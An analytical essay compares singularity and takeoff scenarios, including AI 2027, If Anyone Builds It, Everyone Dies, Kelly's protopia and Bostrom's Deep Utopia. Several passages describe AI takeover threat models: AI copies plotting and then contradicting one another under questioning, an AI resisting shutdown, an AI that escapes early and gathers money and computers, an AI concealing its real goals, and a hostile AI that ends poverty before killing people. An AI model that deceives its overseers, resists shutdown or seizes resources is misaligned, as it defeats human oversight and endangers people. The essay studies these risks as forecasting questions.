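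In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of its AI, Agent-4, share, so they can no longer coordinate easily. Researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work, and the copies contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement is also misaligned at first, but it reasons in readable English, so people can see any plotting. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To keep its lead, OpenBrain takes over most of its American competitors' chips, which gives it five times the computing power of the Chinese project.

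Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. The delay matters because people use it to find out the AI's goals before it designs its successor. They also need luck. The researchers cannot check the superintelligence themselves, and some beg for more time but do not get it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their technical assumptions optimistic and do not recommend the plan. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) changes two of the assumptions by putting three American companies within a month of one another and having Agent-4 resist being shut down.

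For a couple of years, ordinary people would struggle to tell which ending they were in. Both endings contain almost the same passage about AI managing job losses so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. In the race ending, most diseases have cures and poverty has ended before the killing starts. If a hostile AI would have reasons to provide prosperity, then prosperity is poor evidence that a singularity is going well.

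The slowdown ending might also turn bad later. The scenario leaves open whether the committee that controls the AI gives up that power or uses it to end democracy.

### Does extinction require a sudden change?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares predict the worst outcome in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes their thesis that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. The thesis sets a condition on methods but not on speed.

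Most of the argument for dystopia applies whether change is sudden or gradual. Developers train a modern AI until it performs well rather than writing its goals, and training can produce goals that nobody intended. A superintelligence with such goals would seek resources that people need, and it would win a conflict over them.

Speed is more relevant to the claim that developers get only one try. They can test a system safely only while it is too weak to defeat them, and what they learn may not apply to one that is strong enough. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, said that it depends on "FOOM", a very abrupt intelligence explosion. She withdrew that statement in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal to her review, but maintained that the book's scenario makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems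 before it.

She is right that the book's argument depends on a break between systems whose failures people can survive and one whose failure they can't, but that break need not be short. In the story Yudkowsky and Soares use as an illustration, the AI escapes before it is superintelligent and spends a long time gathering money, helpers and computers. A slow takeoff would also contain the break, but people could first practise on a series of similar but weaker systems.

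The value of practice depends on whether people notice the failures. Suppose that developers build 20 generations of AI, and each has a 5% chance of a flaw that would be fatal if it went unnoticed. If testers never find such flaws, the chance of at least one fatal flaw is 64%. If they find nine out of ten in time, the chance of missing at least one falls to about 10%. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo said in an interview that hidden failures, such as an AI that conceals its real goals, are a core reason to expect trouble.

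People also have to use the time. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a post of 1 April 2022 in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". If he is right about the effort, ten more years might achieve little.

Kokotajlo's team has since described the future it would prefer in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo still puts the risk of total catastrophe under this plan at roughly 15%, and the team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Together these figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan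 and avoid catastrophe.

### Protopia

Kelly thinks it is a mistake to aim for or expect either utopia or dystopia. He coined "protopia" for his alternative in a blog post that Eklof's *Protopia* (2024) dates to 19 May 2011. Critics had been calling him a technological utopian, and he answered that he had never met a utopia he would want to live in.

A protopia is a world that gets slightly better each year. Kelly puts the gain at 1% or 2%, which is too little to notice at the time but large once it compounds. Over 300 years, 1% a year multiplies the starting amount by 20, and 2% multiplies it by 380. Problems do not go away. In his earlier description in *Slouching towards Protopia*, Kelly wrote that a protopia produces as many new problems as new benefits. Ships made shipwrecks possible, and cheap food led to obesity. He expects AI to cause the greatest problems yet because he considers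 it the most powerful invention so far.

In Kelly's account, the number of choices people have keeps growing. Three centuries ago most people could be farmers or perhaps blacksmiths, and now they can be chefs, mathematicians or web designers. Kelly also says that the world may be 49% bad and 51% good, but that figure fits his theory badly. If the good share rose by one percentage point a year, it would reach 100% in 49 years, producing the utopia he thinks impossible. Only a quantity with no upper limit, such as the number of choices, can keep compounding.

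Kelly argues that utopia is impossible because problems are what push people to improve things. He also considers it undesirable because it would be boring and would fix one set of values for people who keep changing their minds, so a utopia that suited one person would confine another.

He thinks dystopias dominate our picture of the future because they make exciting films and are easy to imagine, just as there are far more ways to wreck a skyscraper than to build one. He also told Big Think that dystopias do not last, because greedy warlords soon impose some order. This is a fair point about social collapse, but it does not apply to the bad outcomes in the table. In the race ending, society stays orderly until almost everyone dies, and a world of gradual disempowerment might be very stable.

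Kurzweil's threshold for the singularity in 2045 is a billionfold increase in effective intelligence. Gains of 1% or 2% a year could eventually add up to that, but even at 2% it would take about 1,050 years. Kelly sees no need for such a leap and writes, "We don't need a singularity to have a better world."

The two kinds of growth can still coexist, because Kelly measures how good life is and Kurzweil measures what minds and machines can do. Computing power could double every year while people's lives improved by only 2%, if most of the new capability went into solving problems that earlier capability had caused. Kelly's soft singularity seems to require something like this, since small annual gains have to lead to a world that works differently. If so, protopia is compatible with Vinge's soft takeoff, but not with a change so fast that problems accumulate before anyone can deal with them.

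Kelly admits that protopia fails if a catastrophe interrupts the compounding. A disaster that halved everything people had built would undo 35 years of 2% growth or 70 years of 1% growth. If such a disaster had a one-in-35 chance of happening each year, it would cancel 2% growth in the long run. Extinction would end growth permanently. A protopian therefore has to worry about rare disasters as much as any pessimist does, and ordinary annual progress is little evidence of how likely they are.

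A simple count of options could also make gradual disempowerment look like an improvement. People could have more jobs, products and places to choose from every year, at least for a while, but less say over how society develops.

### Heaven, Hell and Prevail

Joel Garreau, a reporter at *The Washington Post*, interviewed people working on genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology, and described three scenarios for the future in *Radical Evolution* (2005). Kurzweil represents Heaven, in which the technologies end disease, ageing and poverty. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, represents Hell, in which the same technologies destroy humanity, either through the actions of a small group or by accident. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier represents Prevail.

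Heaven and Hell follow the same steep curve of technical progress and differ only in where it leads. Both correspond to the table's top row, and in both people have little control over the course. In Prevail, people do have control. They muddle through, change direction and refuse some of what technology offers. Garreau does not present Prevail as a midpoint between the other two scenarios. Lanier would measure progress by how well people connect with one another, not by how powerful their machines are.

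Prevail depends on people responding faster as threats arrive faster. Garreau has cited United Airlines Flight 93 on 11 September 2001, when the passengers learned by telephone what had happened to other hijacked planes and worked out a response in under an hour. But they were a few dozen people facing an obvious danger together. A society that disagrees about whether there is any danger, and whose institutions need years to pass a law, may not speed up as they did. Prevail is therefore most plausible if the takeoff is soft and gives clear warnings.

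Garreau's Prevail scenario and Kelly's protopia both allow for failure and repair. But Kelly expects progress to continue as long as nothing breaks it, while Prevail requires people to choose the direction of progress.

### What would people do in a solved world?

In *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend makes everyone else rich by today's standards. Kokotajlo expects people to have more than they need materially, but he is unsure what would happen to their politics, ideologies and religions.

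Bostrom considers a more extreme version of this question in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that the technology works, nobody misuses it and everyone shares the benefits, and asks what people would then live for. The loss of jobs is the easier part of the problem, because retired people and children already manage without them, and a culture could teach people to enjoy leisure.

Most leisure also has a practical purpose. People exercise to stay healthy, study to learn and shop to find things they like. If a pill could keep them fit, a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains and an AI were better than they are at predicting what they like, they would no longer need to do any of these. Bostrom extends the point to parenting. Parents might still want to look after their children, but a robot could do many of the tasks better.

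Kelly's worry about boredom combines two worries, that people would feel bored and that their lives would be dull. With sufficiently advanced control over the brain, people could choose never to feel bored, but someone who contentedly counted blades of grass for a thousand years might still be leading a dull life. Bostrom thinks many good things would remain, including pleasure, beautiful experiences and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also create purposes. A golfer who wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club has a goal that no machine can achieve for her. Some purposes would come from other people. If a friend wants you to write the speech for her wedding, an AI can't do it for you, even if its speech would be better.

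These answers are most convincing for people who already find games, friendship and ritual worthwhile. They are less helpful to someone who has spent their life trying to cure a disease that an AI suddenly cures. Gradual change would give that person time to find another purpose, and would let a new generation grow up with different expectations. But the person could also spend 20 years watching their usefulness disappear. Bostrom's question arises whether change is sudden or gradual, because it concerns where people end up.

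### Two novels

*Accelerando* (2005), a novel Vinge listed as soft, shows what a gradual Singularity might be like to live through. It follows several generations of one family through the twenty-first century. Early on, Manfred Macx stores so much of his memory in his computer glasses that when a thief takes them, he barely knows who he is. Decades later, machines that grew out of automated finance are dismantling the inner planets for raw material, and ordinary humans can't understand the economy or compete in it. No single day separates these two worlds, and characters on a tiny starship even argue about whether the Singularity has happened. One dates it to 1969, when the network that became the internet carried its first messages. Vinge had predicted that people might have such disputes about a soft takeoff.

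Greg Bear's "Blood Music", Vinge's one hard example, became a novel in 1985. In it, the biologist Vergil Ulam makes his own white blood cells intelligent. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself. The cells improve his body, rebuild it and then spread, transforming most of North America within weeks. The people they absorb live on in the cells' shared mind, and some seem content there.

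Neither novel fits neatly into the table. The soft takeoff ends with human beings as refugees in their own solar system, and the hard one may be a kind of heaven. Bear's story also shows why how sudden a change seems depends on who is living through it. His cells live through many generations in a short time for Ulam. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, a community of AIs that thinks 200 times as fast as people lives through about a century in six months.

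### "The Rapture for nerds"

Another of Stross's characters dismisses the Singularity as the Christian Rapture recycled for atheists. Some Christians believe that in the Rapture, God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. The related phrase "the Rapture for nerds" comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998).

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, develops the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), mainly with reference to Kurzweil and Moravec. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and expected a new one soon, in which the faithful would have purified bodies. In Geraci's account, popular books about AI replace the corrupt world with the weak and mortal body, and the purified bodies with minds that live in machines. He also argues that these promises have brought researchers prestige and funding.

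The singularity does resemble a religious prediction, especially in Kurzweil, who hopes to recreate his dead father from letters, photographs and memories. But a prediction can resemble a religious one and still be true. Several religions have taught that the world will end in fire, and astronomers have good evidence, independent of any scripture, that the Sun will scorch the Earth in the distant future. To show that machines won't surpass people, a critic has to find a fault in the arguments about machines.

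The comparison does give a reason to be careful with testimony, because people who badly want to escape death may accept weak evidence that they will. Kelly named a related suspicion the Maes–Garreau law, partly after Joel Garreau, who wrote *Radical Evolution*. The suspicion is that forecasters tend to put the technology that would save them just inside their own expected lifetimes. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the Singularity. But Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no such pattern when they examined a large collection of AI predictions in 2012.

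The religious reading also fits some versions of the Singularity much better than others. An apocalypse involves a break in history and a new world for the saved. Kurzweil predicts the new world, but he expects the change to take years. Yudkowsky and Soares predict the end of humanity, with nobody saved. Kelly's soft singularity has neither feature, since it takes a century and continues to produce problems.

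### Who gains from "soft" and "gentle"?

"Soft" can also mean comfortable or safe, so a reader who does not know Vinge's definition may well take the term as a reassurance. "Gentle" is more misleading because it normally describes how someone treats others. The title "The Twenty-Year Singularity" would have made the same claim about speed without reassuring readers.

The reassurance is useful to companies that build AI. Customers are more likely to adopt a technology described as gentle, investors are less likely to fear a public backlash, and legislators may see less need for strict rules. This doesn't prove that Altman chose the word "gentle" for those reasons, or that he is wrong. Alarming words can also serve interests. "Explosion" and "doom" attract readers and donors to organisations that work on AI risk, and a company that warns that its product is terribly powerful is also advertising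 that power.

Even people who want strict limits choose flattering words. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their preferred course a slowdown, but it is slow only compared with a race to superintelligence. The economy would double roughly every year, and Rodriguez and Cox observe that this course would feel faster than any period in human history.

A forecaster can avoid most of this by giving a length of time, the start and end points, and a separate judgement of who would be better or worse off. The word "gentle" most easily obscures the last of these.
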